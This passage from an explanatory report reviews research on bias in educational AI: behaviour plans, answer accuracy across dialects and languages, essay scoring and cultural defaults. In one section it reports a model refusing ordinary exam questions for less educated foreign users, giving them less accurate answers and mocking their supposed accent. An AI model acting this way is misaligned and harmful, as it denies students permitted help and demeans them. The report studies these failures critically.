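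The counselling study's results seem to show the opposite, because its models rated Black students more favourably than unlabelled ones after a vague negative description. But it used explicit labels and multiple-choice ratings, while Common Sense Media used names and written plans. An experiment in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) is closer to Common Sense Media's behaviour test, though it stated the student's race outright. It used an AI tool that writes individualised education programmes, the plans American schools must make for students with disabilities. In July 2024, the tool suggested timers to keep a student on task in 48% of the plans for one racial or ethnic group, but in no more than 10% for two others. All the plans included a system for reinforcing good behaviour, whatever the student's race.

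After Chalkbeat asked about the findings, Google turned off the Classroom shortcut that generated behaviour strategies to do more testing. It is unclear whether Google later restored it. Without the shortcut, teachers can still type the same request into Gemini.

MagicSchool kept its tool and said it would work with Common Sense Media on detecting bias and encouraging teachers to review the output more closely. A statement still on its website in May 2026 describes bias warnings, extra review steps for sensitive plans, and checks by experts and software. MagicSchool also requires teachers to agree not to enter students' names. If they comply, the model will not receive the names that Common Sense Media tested, though other details in a teacher's description could still suggest a student's race. The statement includes no test results showing whether the plans have become fairer.

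Torney suggested that companies consider withdrawing these tools until they improve them. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises schools not to use AI for behaviour plans at all, because a good plan draws on information from several sources over a long period and the tools have only what the teacher types in.

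## Less accurate answers for some students

A wrong answer from a chatbot teaches a student something false even if the tone is friendly, while a curt but correct answer may only sting. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* uses the term *quality-of-service harm* for cases where a system doesn't work equally well for different people. A student suffers this harm when who they are or how they write gets them a wrong answer, a thinner explanation or a refusal, while a classmate who asks the same question gets a good answer.

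Gaps in accuracy are easier to interpret than most differences in feedback and tutoring, because exam questions have an answer key. If a model is right 95% of the time for one group and 85% for another, the second group is clearly worse off. However, answering multiple-choice questions correctly is only a small part of teaching.

### Biographies placed before exam questions

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B on 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions that test whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. All three models date from early 2024 and have long since been replaced. Each question followed a short first-person biography that indicated the user's education, command of English or country, except in a control version with no biography.

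The table gives the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly. A refusal counts as a failure to answer correctly.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

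Neither being Iranian nor having less education lowered Claude's accuracy much on its own. Accuracy was about 2 points lower for the less educated American user than for the more educated one, but the same difference in education lowered it by more than 25 points for the Iranian user.

Llama's scores also fell a long way, but the more educated American got worse answers than the less educated one, which doesn't suggest bias against less educated users. Perhaps the irrelevant text in the biographies made a small model less accurate. On the misconception questions, Llama did better for the less educated Iranian (50%) than with no biography (44%).

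Claude's 69.3% comes from a single biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested a second set of biographies, with one man and one woman from each country. With these, Claude's science accuracy for less educated users was about 80% for Iranians, 83–85% for Chinese users and 92% for Americans. The pattern was the same, but the drop for Iranians shrank from 26 points to about 16. GPT-4 also lost 2 or 3 points in this set for less educated users from every country.

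### Refusals and condescension

Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography and 3.0% for less educated Americans. GPT-4 and Llama refused no more often with a biography than without one. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, the topics Claude refused included nuclear power, anatomy, women's health and the 9/11 attacks. It often answered the same question correctly for other users, so it did not lack the knowledge. In one refusal it cited the user's background and added, "I would not want to guess and possibly mislead you."

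The researchers also read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users and in less than 1% of those to more educated users. Most replies weren't refusals, so refusals with such language made up a few percent of all Claude's replies to less educated users.

Some of the mockery looks like role-play. One reply included the stage direction "speaks in simple, broken English", and another imitated the user's supposed accent. The prompt was a first-person biography followed directly by a question, so Claude may have taken the biography as a character to play. If it did, some of its wrong answers may also have been role-play, and the results would be weaker evidence of how the model treats a student whose details reach it through a school profile. The biographies also made caricature more likely, because GPT-4 wrote many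 of them in response to a request for someone "very uneducated" and sometimes added that the person spoke poor English.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this behaviour from human feedback. Raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, and a model trained on their ratings might learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. The study didn't test this explanation.

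### How close a biography is to real use

Few students describe themselves when they ask a question, but a chatbot with memory can build up a profile of them. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes a small pilot in which models kept notes on two invented users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 started with three facts and ended with more than 120 inferred attributes. The instructions encouraged this by telling the models to keep earlier notes.

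Past conversations can also reveal a user's background without any notes. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), an open model predicted people's country, gender and age bracket from anonymised ChatGPT histories. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Neither study tested whether such predictions make later answers less accurate.

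No one seems to have published a repeat of the biography test on the leading models of 2026. In the closest study from that year, Haq and Saldías asked two small open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Only one of them, Gemma 3 12B, refused any requests, and it was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user was "Black Male" than "White Male". But only 38 of its 1,743 refusals were outright. In the rest, it avoided the task in some other way, such as asking for the full prompt.

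For African American English, Haq and Saldías's counts don't support their conclusion that writing in dialect gets round the model's safety training. The dialect prompts had no biography, and standard English prompts without a biography got round the training in almost as many cases (95, against 116 for African American English). Leaving out the biography is therefore enough to explain most of the fall in refusals.

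### Requests in less fluent English

The student's own English is a more realistic clue. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took writing requests that real users had made in Chinese and had a model translate each one into English at proficiency levels from 1 to 4 on five scales: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). Then 34 open models answered a sample of 5,000 translations, and another model rated the answers from 1 to 5.

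On the scales kept in the main analysis, each extra point of fluency was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better. Moving from the bottom of one scale to the top would therefore add at most 0.4 points, compared with about 0.2 for a model ten times larger. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their answers, but they did copy weak organisation and plain vocabulary, so a student who asks for help with a letter because her English is limited may get a weaker letter.

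Some of this gap may be reasonable. A request that scores low on content is vaguer, and people often give vague answers to vague requests too. Poor spelling and punctuation had one of the larger effects, and it's harder to justify giving students worse answers because of them.

### Questions in African American English

Models judge speakers of African American English more harshly and may also answer their questions less accurately. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 1,333 logic puzzles and 2,850 exam questions from 57 subjects, in both standard English and African American English. The last column of the table shows the average drop in accuracy across all seven models.

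| Subject | GPT-4 Turbo, standard English | GPT-4 Turbo, African American English | Average drop, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and maths | 82.1% | 74.5% | 7 points |
| Social science | 85.3% | 71.1% | 11 points |
| Humanities | 80.4% | 68.7% | 10 points |
| Logic puzzles | 63.8% | 62.0% | 4 points |

The models' explanations also became simpler. On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives easier texts higher scores, the score for GPT-4 Turbo's explanations rose from 40.5 to 48.5, a move from roughly college level towards late high school level. Scores rose for all seven models, by 5 to 11 points. The simpler explanations may have lost content or may just have been clearer, and neither this scale nor the grade-level formulas can show which.

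When the researchers asked each model 100 of the questions ten times each, the answers to the dialect versions also varied more. A student who writes in dialect and checks an answer by asking again would be more likely to get a different one.

These results depend on how well a language model converted the exam questions into dialect. Its instructions covered 11 grammatical features. Native speakers rated the realism of its conversions at 8 out of 10, but they judged sample sentences written by GPT-4, not the exam questions. The researchers also converted the questions back into standard English and report that the questions kept 93.7% of their meaning. If this means that 6% of the questions became unanswerable, a model that normally gets 80% right and guesses among four options on those questions would lose 3 or 4 percentage points for that reason alone.

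Dunlap and McCoy found that GPT-4o mini used far fewer double negatives than speakers do when it imitated the dialect. They appeared in only 23 of every 10,000 sentences, compared with about 515 in interviews with speakers. A rule-based converter may instead use more dialect features than speakers do. Even the well-known habitual "be" (as in "he be working") appeared in only about 30 of every 10,000 interview sentences.

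For *One Language, Many Gaps* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024), speakers of African American English rewrote 1,216 reasoning questions in their dialect, and other speakers checked that they sounded natural. Almost every model did worse on the rewritten versions. Overall accuracy fell from 89% to 87% for OpenAI's o1, from 87% to 81% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 83% to 72% for GPT-4o. The drops were smaller when Lin and colleagues instead inserted dialect features by rule, so artificial dialect doesn't always exaggerate the gap.

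GPT-4o's large drop comes mostly from questions about planning the steps of a task, where its accuracy fell from 78% to 31%. Asking it to think step by step cut its overall drop from 12 points to 4. The headings for maths and logic in the paper's main table appear to be swapped, because the overall averages only come out right if they are. With the headings corrected, accuracy on maths word problems, the type of question closest to schoolwork, fell by 0.3 points for GPT-4o, 2 for o1 and 4 for Claude, while accuracy on logic questions fell by 5 to 8 points for each model.

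Rewriting by people also has a weakness, because it can change more than dialect. In one of the programming questions, "encode the answer" became "wrap it up", which is less precise in any dialect. Existing collections have a similar problem. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* examined the paired tweets used in Hofmann and colleagues' work on dialect prejudice. In over 10% of cases where it found swearing, the original tweet had more swear words than its standard English version, so some of the models' harsher judgements may be due to the swearing rather than the dialect.

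A smaller study found no clear gap for African American English. In *That Ain't Right*, Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots 100 factual questions and had people mark the answers. Error rates in African American English were within 3 points of those in standard English, but 100 questions are too few to rule out a gap of about 5 points. The chatbots did much worse in West African Pidgin, which about 140 million people speak. Error rates rose from 54% to 64% for GPT-4o mini and from 56% to 69% for Grok 2. In a question about NASA, one chatbot mistook the Pidgin exclamation "Chai" for the name of a scientist.

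Models from 2024 and 2025 probably answered questions in African American English somewhat less accurately. The best of them seem to have lost a few points on human-written questions, and fewer in maths. None of these studies covers a leading model from 2026.

### Questions in other languages

*Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) compared English with six other languages on teaching tasks. In the tutoring task, a model had to lead a simulated student from a wrong solution to the right answer without revealing it. The score combines how often the student reached the right answer with how often the student did so unaided. These are the results for GPT-4o, one of the two best models in the study.

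| Language | Tutoring score | Conversations where the tutor gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 94.7% | 2.5% |
| Ukrainian | 91.2% | 3.5% |
| Hindi | 90.5% | 8.5% |
| Telugu | 50.1% | 40.5% |
| Czech | 43.8% | 32.5% |

Telugu has about 96 million speakers, mostly in southern India, but makes up only 0.02% of Common Crawl, compared with 43% for English. This lack of training text is a likely cause of Telugu's low score. It can't be the only cause of such gaps, because Hindi scored nearly as well as English despite also being scarce online relative to its number of speakers.

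In a different task, GPT-4o had to choose which of four misconceptions explained a student's mistake. It was right 97.6% of the time in English and 95.2% in Telugu. Yet it often failed to guide Telugu speakers past their mistakes, so a test of knowledge alone would not have shown most of the gap between the two languages.

Gupta and colleagues warn that they can't attribute every difference to the models. They used machine translation for much of the material, and the translations were harder to follow than the English originals. The simulated student was a weaker model that may have struggled in Telugu. The Czech conversations switched between formal and informal language often enough to be distracting.

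By late 2026, the leading models no longer did worse on average on questions in languages other than English. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected over 220,000 questions from local exams in 91 languages and translated each into English. GPT-5.5 got 77.5% right in the original language and 71.3% in English. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 also did better in the original. Most open models still did better in English. The small Llama 3.1 8B got 47.0% right in English and 34.7% in the original, where guessing would give 25%. A school that runs a small model on its own computers to save money may therefore still give students worse answers in their own language than in English.

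Students in some places may still get less accurate answers, despite the better results in the original languages. Those results may partly reflect problems with translation, which can lose a detail that the question depends on and so lower the English scores. The averages also hide large differences between languages and regions. The leading models were about 14 points less accurate on facts found mainly in local sources, such as regional history or folk traditions, than on widely documented facts about a place. This gap would matter more to a student preparing for a local history exam than to one revising physics.

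The quality of a tutor's answers is hard to measure in languages with little training text. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages generally gave tutoring answers higher marks than GPT-5.2 did, especially for teaching quality and linguistic accuracy. Using a model as the judge could therefore make a tutor look worse in these languages than it is.

### What a five-point gap adds up to

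Suppose two students each ask a chatbot ten questions a week for a 15-week term, or 150 in all. The chatbot is right 95% of the time for one student and 90% for the other.

expected wrong answers = number of questions × (1 − accuracy)

The first student can expect 7.5 wrong answers over the term and the second 15. If errors occur independently, the first student has a 60% chance of getting no wrong answers in a given week, and the second a 35% chance. With a weaker chatbot, the same five-point gap would make a smaller relative difference. At 75% and 70% accuracy, the students would get 37.5 and 45 wrong answers, so the second student would still get 7.5 more, but that is only a fifth more than the first.

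High accuracy also makes errors harder to catch. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) argues that people come to rely on a system that is right 95% of the time in a way they wouldn't if it were right only 70% of the time. A student who knows the subject fairly well will still notice some mistakes. If the first student catches 60% of the chatbot's errors and the second only 30%, the first will still believe 3 false answers at the end of the term, and the second will believe 10 or 11.

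## Bias in scoring student work

A scorer is biased if it gives systematically different marks to work of equal quality from different groups of students. A gap in average marks doesn't prove bias. If one group averages 4.2 out of 6 and another 3.6, the first may have written better essays, perhaps after better teaching, and an accurate scorer would then produce the same gap. Equal averages don't prove that a scorer is fair either, since it may have marked down the stronger group.

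To tell these cases apart, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the model, and they nearly always use human marks. But human markers disagree with one another and can be biased themselves. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, point out that when a model departs from the human marks for one group, it may be adding a bias or removing one. They claim only to measure bias relative to human markers, and the same limit applies to most studies of AI scoring.

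### The ETS test and score compression

In 2024, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of the testing organisation ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. The model used the same six-point scale and scoring guide as the expert human markers, and neither was given the students' race. According to The Hechinger Report, GPT-4o's average scores were lower than the human markers' for every group, by about 1.1 points for Asian American students and about 0.9 points for White, Black and Hispanic students. Johnson and Zhang wrote that this difference "doesn't seem fair" and could not explain it.

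A scorer that ignores race completely could produce the same result through score compression, which means using a narrower range of marks than human markers do. Suppose a scorer leaves the lowest mark at 1 and shrinks every distance above it by a third:

compressed score = 1 + ⅔ × (human score − 1)

| Students | Human average | GPT-4o average | Human average after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
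| All | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Asian American | 4.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The formula takes more off high marks than low ones, and Asian American students had the highest average from the human markers. It also turns a 6 into a 4.3, which is consistent with GPT-4o giving only three essays a 6, while the human markers gave 732 essays that mark.

Compression still does harm, because if a school required a 5 for an advanced class, the group with the most strong writers would lose the most places. But this is a different fault from giving equally good essays different scores. The averages above can't show whether GPT-4o did that. A researcher would have to compare students with equal human scores, for example by checking whether, among essays that people marked 5, the model scored Asian American writers lower than others.

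The raw averages may even point to the wrong group. A reader who commented on the article calculated that GPT-4o's averages were 73% of the human ones for Black and Hispanic students and 77% for White students. Since each group lost about 0.9 points, the human averages must have been roughly 3.3 and 3.9. Compression alone would take 0.8 points off the first and 1.0 off the second. Black and Hispanic students therefore seem to have lost slightly more than compression predicts, and White students slightly less. These differences, which the raw averages don't show, are only about 0.1 points and come from rounded figures, so they are only a reason to check further.

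*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) shows that the same model can compress scores by different amounts depending on the prompt. Human marks for 24,728 American school essays had a standard deviation of 1.01 points. Llama 3.1 70B's marks had a standard deviation of 0.72 when the prompt gave only the six-point scale, and 0.91 when it included a full marking guide. The guide also cut the model's average harshness from 0.39 points to 0.05.

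### Comparing students with equal human scores

Kwako and Ormerod trained XLNet, an older language model, on marked essays and compared the marks it gave to different groups of students. They weighted the essays so that both groups in each comparison had the same distribution of human scores. With this weighting, XLNet's marks were 0.06 standard deviations higher for girls than for boys, and 0.07 standard deviations lower for Black students than for White students.

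Even this method can find a bias where there is none, because human marks are partly luck. An essay that gets a 4 may deserve a 3 or a 5. If it comes from a group that usually does well, it is more likely to be a strong essay that was unlucky. Suppose chance accounts for a fifth of the variation in marks within each group. The best estimate of an essay's quality is then:

expected quality = 0.8 × human score + 0.2 × group average

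If two groups average 3.5 and 4.5, the essays marked 4 have an average quality of 3.9 in the first group and 4.1 in the second. A perfect scorer would give the second set higher marks and so look biased by 0.2 points. This effect could explain XLNet's gaps, which are small enough and run in the same direction as the gaps in the human averages.

### Writers with a different first language

Several studies have tested whether models score second-language writers fairly. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave GPT-4o about 5,600 essays by American students. In separate sessions, they asked it to guess the writer's gender, guess whether the writer was a native speaker of English, and score the essay. Its scores differed more from human scores for non-native speakers it had correctly identified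 than for those it had misidentified. Gender had little effect, and GPT-4o guessed it for only about 8% of essays.

GPT-4o guessed whether students were native English speakers and scored their essays in separate sessions, so the guess itself can't have influenced the score. Its scoring errors were also larger for native speakers it had failed to recognise as native. This suggests an explanation other than GPT-4o marking students unfairly once it recognises them as non-native speakers. Essays in unusual English may be harder to score the way people do, whoever wrote them.

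The pattern also depends heavily on one topic, distance learning, which 374 of the 561 non-native speakers wrote about. On one of the other five topics, the relationship was reversed. The paper reports larger errors for the recognised non-native speakers but does not specify whether their marks were too low or too high.

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, further on 480 marked essays, then had it score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. The essays came in equal numbers from speakers of 11 first languages. The public data gives the human marks only as low, medium or high bands, so Gayed compared the model's scores within each band. In every band, the model gave higher average scores to speakers of European languages (German, French, Italian and Spanish) than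 to speakers of East Asian ones (Japanese, Korean and Chinese). The gap was about 0.2 points on a five-point scale in the low band and about 0.3 in the other two.

This affected which band the model gave an essay. Of the essays that human markers had placed in the low band, the model rated as medium 51% of those by speakers of European languages, but only 34% of those by speakers of East Asian languages. In the high band, it agreed with the human markers on 86% of the German speakers' essays and 52% of the Japanese speakers'.

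Gayed ruled out the explanation that the model favoured the language groups it had seen most in training, because Chinese speakers wrote more of the 480 training essays than any other group, yet their scores were below average for their band. He could not rule out real differences in quality within the bands. The high band runs from 4.0 to 5.0, so one group may have had more essays near the top. The table compares the share of each group that human markers put in the high band with how far the model's scores for that group were above or below the band average, in standard deviations.

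| First language | Essays in the high band | Model's offset within bands |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 |
| French | 42% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 29% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 |

The languages are in almost the same order in both columns, which favours the explanation based on quality. Hindi speakers rank high, near French speakers, and Arabic speakers rank low, near Korean speakers, so the split isn't really between Europe and East Asia.

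But essay quality probably doesn't explain the whole offset. If marks in each region follow a bell curve, the share of essays in each band implies a real gap of only about 0.1 points within the medium and high bands, a third of the gap in the model's scores. Random error in the human marks would account for some of the rest. A modest bias against weaker-scoring language groups remains plausible, and ETS could settle the question by releasing the original marks.

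*Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compared language models with PEG, an older scoring engine that combines more than 800 features of the writing. It used 541 essays by American third- and fourth-graders, many of them English learners, which human markers had scored from 6 to 30. PEG agreed more closely with the human markers than GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4 did. But PEG's errors were 0.69 points larger for English learners than for other students, while the language models' errors were about the same size for both groups.

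The comparison changed when Huang and Wilson controlled for the human score. English learner status then explained about 1% of the variation in errors for GPT-4o, 0.9% for Gemini and 1.6% for Claude. These effects were statistically significant, but PEG's 0.6% was not. They conclude that language models reduce the obvious bias but leave a subtler one. The small difference between PEG and Gemini is weak evidence for that conclusion, and a share of variation doesn't show whether English learners got marks that were too low or too high.

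A stronger reason for concern is how models mark grammar. Kucia and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B marked the grammar of 6,482 essays by English learners about a point lower than people did on a five-point scale, but marked cohesion only 0.12 points lower. The prompt didn't mention that the writers were still learning English, and human markers may have made allowances for this. Because every writer was an English learner, the result doesn't show how the model would have marked native speakers who made the same mistakes.

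*Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (Fan and Yun, 2026) did include native speakers, but it tested smaller models trained only to score essays. Among essays with high human marks, one model underrated second-language writers relative to native speakers by a tenth of the scale, and another by a fifth. However, all the native speakers' essays came from one collection, and most of the second-language writers' essays came from another with its own marking scale. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between the two sets of human markers.

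### Changing the wording of an answer

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by altering an answer and checking whether its score changes. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote answers to 60 questions in maths, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each one with grammar errors, in informal language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They asked Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to mark the content out of 10 and told them not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English.

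| Change to the essay | Points lost with Llama | Points lost with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In maths and programming, the same changes made almost no difference. The largest statistically significant loss was 0.40 points, for non-native phrasing in maths with Qwen. One reason may be that rewording doesn't affect a step like "2x = 8, so x = 4", while slang can make an argument vaguer as well as less formal. Jadhav and colleagues gave each question a single human score, so nobody marked the rewritten essays separately to check that they were as good as the originals. The models also gave most maths answers nearly full marks, which left little room for a penalty to appear.

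Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*, took 5,875 real essays by American students and used software to insert spelling errors, Spanish nouns, Spanish words that resemble their English equivalents, such as "océano", or mixed phrases such as "en la Earth". GPT-4o scored every version with instructions to judge the content and ignore language errors. It also scored the unaltered essays twice, to measure how much scores vary when the text is unchanged.

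The insertions lowered scores on average by more than that baseline. Spelling errors lowered them most, partly because the software could misspell any word but could only replace certain words with Spanish. In the weakest quarter of essays, the scores mostly became erratic. After the software replaced 40% of the eligible words with similar Spanish ones, one essay rose from 15 to 60 out of 100 and another fell from 45 to 0. An average would hide both changes, even though each would affect a student's mark. The experiment shows that GPT-4o couldn't fully follow the instruction, but it is weaker evidence of how large the penalty would be in a real classroom, because few bilingual students write the way this software does.

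### African American English in maths answers

Hofmann and colleagues' work on hidden stereotypes gives reason to expect models to mark down answers written in African American English. In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues looked for this penalty in 394 real answers from ASSISTments, an online maths platform. Each answer contained at least one of four grammatical features of the dialect, as in "We didn't get no cards!" One of the researchers wrote a second version of each answer with those features changed to standard English, and GPT-4o scored both versions from 0 to 4.

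The dialect versions scored 0.02 points lower on average (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.09), which rules out a large penalty for the features the researchers changed. There could still be a large penalty for the dialect as a whole, because they changed only one feature per answer, and many of the "standard" copies still contained other dialect features and typos. At least one copy also changed the mathematical meaning of the answer. The student had written that "no one can't pay no more than" 12 dollars, but the copy said that anyone could pay more than that.

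Siedahmed and colleagues then tried a second prompt, which listed the four features and told GPT-4o not to mark students down for using them. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the standard copies. The researchers treat this as a sign that better prompts could reduce bias.

But the second prompt also left out a requirement in the first, which reserved full marks for correct work "with complete explanation or justification". Dropping that requirement would raise everyone's scores, especially on questions that ask students to explain their thinking, so the gain can't be attributed to the instruction about dialect. At most, the instruction might explain why the dialect answers gained 0.08 points more than the copies did. That difference is 0.06 in the paper's own table of averages, and the researchers didn't test whether it could be due to chance.

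The lack of a penalty in maths doesn't contradict the evidence on essays. Siedahmed and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which GPT-4 reacted more strongly to African American English in a good essay than to poor writing in a bad one. Marking an essay involves judging its language to some extent, which someone marking a maths explanation can mostly ignore.

### Social class and stated demographics

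Maths answers can contain clues to a student's social class even when the grammar is standard. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, presented at a conference in April 2026, had eight models mark two versions of a six-question maths worksheet 30 times each. In one version, a mother buys organic quinoa at Whole Foods, an expensive supermarket, and in the other she buys rice at Dollar General, a discount chain. Both versions had four correct answers and should have scored 67%.

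Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the poorer student's worksheet 10 points lower out of 100, and GPT-4 Turbo scored it 2 points lower. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference. The other five models gave both versions full marks despite the two wrong answers. Because these models missed the mistakes, their equal scores can't show whether they would penalize both students' mistakes equally.

Even the 10-point gap may have a cause other than bias. In the published example, the richer student's change from $50 comes to $23.03 and the poorer student's to $23.0. If the models were given the same text, there was a mathematical reason to score the first answer higher. Running the test 30 times doesn't help, since every run would repeat the error. The experiment needs many pairs of worksheets, with someone checking that the numbers in each pair match.

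Telling a model about a student's demographics can raise the score it gives. *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, presented in March 2026, apparently draws on the same 652 adolescents' texts as *Feedback or Filtering?*. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored the texts out of 100, with and without a demographic profile and with and without a marking guide. Adding a profile raised scores by 2.22 points, and adding a guide lowered them by 3.04. Scores were about the same with both as with neither.

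The paper interprets the rise as overcorrection, in which newer models inflate the marks of marginalised students so that their scoring appears fair. The results by race don't fit this explanation well, because scores rose significantly for White, Hispanic and mixed-race students but not for Black or Asian students. The rise for White students suggests that any personal detail raises scores, perhaps because the texts were about personal growth and the profile made the writer seem more real.

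### Why the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement arises because studies test different things under the same name. A student profile in the prompt can make a model score more leniently for reasons unrelated to the writing, while non-native phrasing changes the text it scores. The same student could gain two points from the profile and lose more than two for the phrasing, so two studies that each tested only one of these effects would reach opposite conclusions about whether the model favours that student.

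Scoring systems also differ in what they reward. The Hechinger Report describes a 2012 study in which e-rater, an older ETS scorer, gave higher marks than human markers did to TOEFL essays by test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Some of these test-takers may have memorised well-built but off-topic paragraphs, which human markers noticed and the software didn't detect. Gayed's model, scoring essays from the same test, gave Korean and Chinese speakers lower marks than human markers did. AI scoring therefore has no single bias for or against these students, and a result for one system is a poor guide to another.

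The same is true of versions of a single model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit based on 110,571 model calls in two languages, tested whether a scorer's strictness changes between versions while its agreement with people stays the same. In four of five comparisons, both changed. A school that checks its scorer against a few human marks after each update would therefore have a good chance of noticing the change, but a fairness result from before the update may no longer hold.

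Many of the studies that found no bias were too small to detect it. UPchieve's comparison of AI estimates with maths test scores used only 66 tutoring sessions, and the large gap it found for Asian students was not statistically significant. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment* (2026), a systematic review of AI assessment for second-language learners, found only nine studies that compared groups of students, with a median of 34 people per group. None compared dialects. Four examined whether scores were biased; two found no significant difference, and two found that models marked lower-proficiency learners with different severity. With 34 students in each group, a study would miss a real gap of 0.3 standard deviations about three times in four, so a modest bias present in all four studies could still produce this even split.

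## Whose culture the models teach from

The same answer from a model can suit some students better than others. Suppose two students ask a chatbot what to do about parents who disapprove of their career plans, and it tells both to explain their feelings calmly and remember that the choice is theirs. This advice may work in a family that treats a career as the student's own decision, but could make the quarrel worse in one that makes such decisions together.

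This comes from the model's cultural default, the culture its answers reflect when nobody specifies one. It isn't demographic bias, because nothing about either student affected the answer. A paired audit can't detect a cultural default, so researchers compare the model's answers with those of people in different countries.

### Putting survey questions to a model

The human answers usually come from the World Values Survey, in which people around the world answer the same questions about religion, family, work and politics. Its latest round covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025).

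*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison. The final version, from 2024, covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The researchers told each model to answer ten questions as "an average human being". Topics included God, abortion, national pride and whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing.

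They then placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which reduces them to two numbers. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and gender equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular ones. The measure of bias is the straight-line distance between the model and a country:

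distance = √((model's x − country's x)² + (model's y − country's y)²)

All five models gave answers resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 units from Finland's and 0.45 from those of the Netherlands, but 4.10 from Jordan's and 3.95 from Ghana's.

When the prompt told GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in a particular country, the average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan, it fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But for about three in ten countries, it stayed the same or grew. GPT-4o matched Finland more closely without the country prompt, which raised the distance from 0.20 to 2.43.

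### Newer models

Recent models answer much more accurately when the prompt names a country. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, had four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, estimate how adults in 40 countries would answer similar questions. The estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position when the prompt named no country, and 0.15 to 0.24 units away when it named one.

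This map's scale differs from that of Tao and colleagues' map, so only the proportions are comparable. Naming the country removed 61–71% of the distance, compared with 35% for GPT-4o. Part of the improvement may come from the task, because these models estimated a whole population's answers instead of answering as one person. Even so, the newest models seem to have fairly accurate information about many countries' values but to use it only when prompted.

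Four of the five countries whose values the models placed least accurately were in East and Southeast Asia. Three of the four models placed countries further towards self-expression than the surveys did. For ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction since about 2000, the models typically reproduced only 45–68% of the movement.

Daryani and colleagues also report that the models' pictures of countries are 4.5 to 7 years behind the latest survey. Some of that lag may be an artefact of the method, which matched each picture to the closest past survey. No picture could be matched to a date after the latest survey, so any error in placing a country could only count as a lag. Claude's picture best matched the latest survey for 36% of countries, compared with about 30% if one of each country's surveys had been picked at random.

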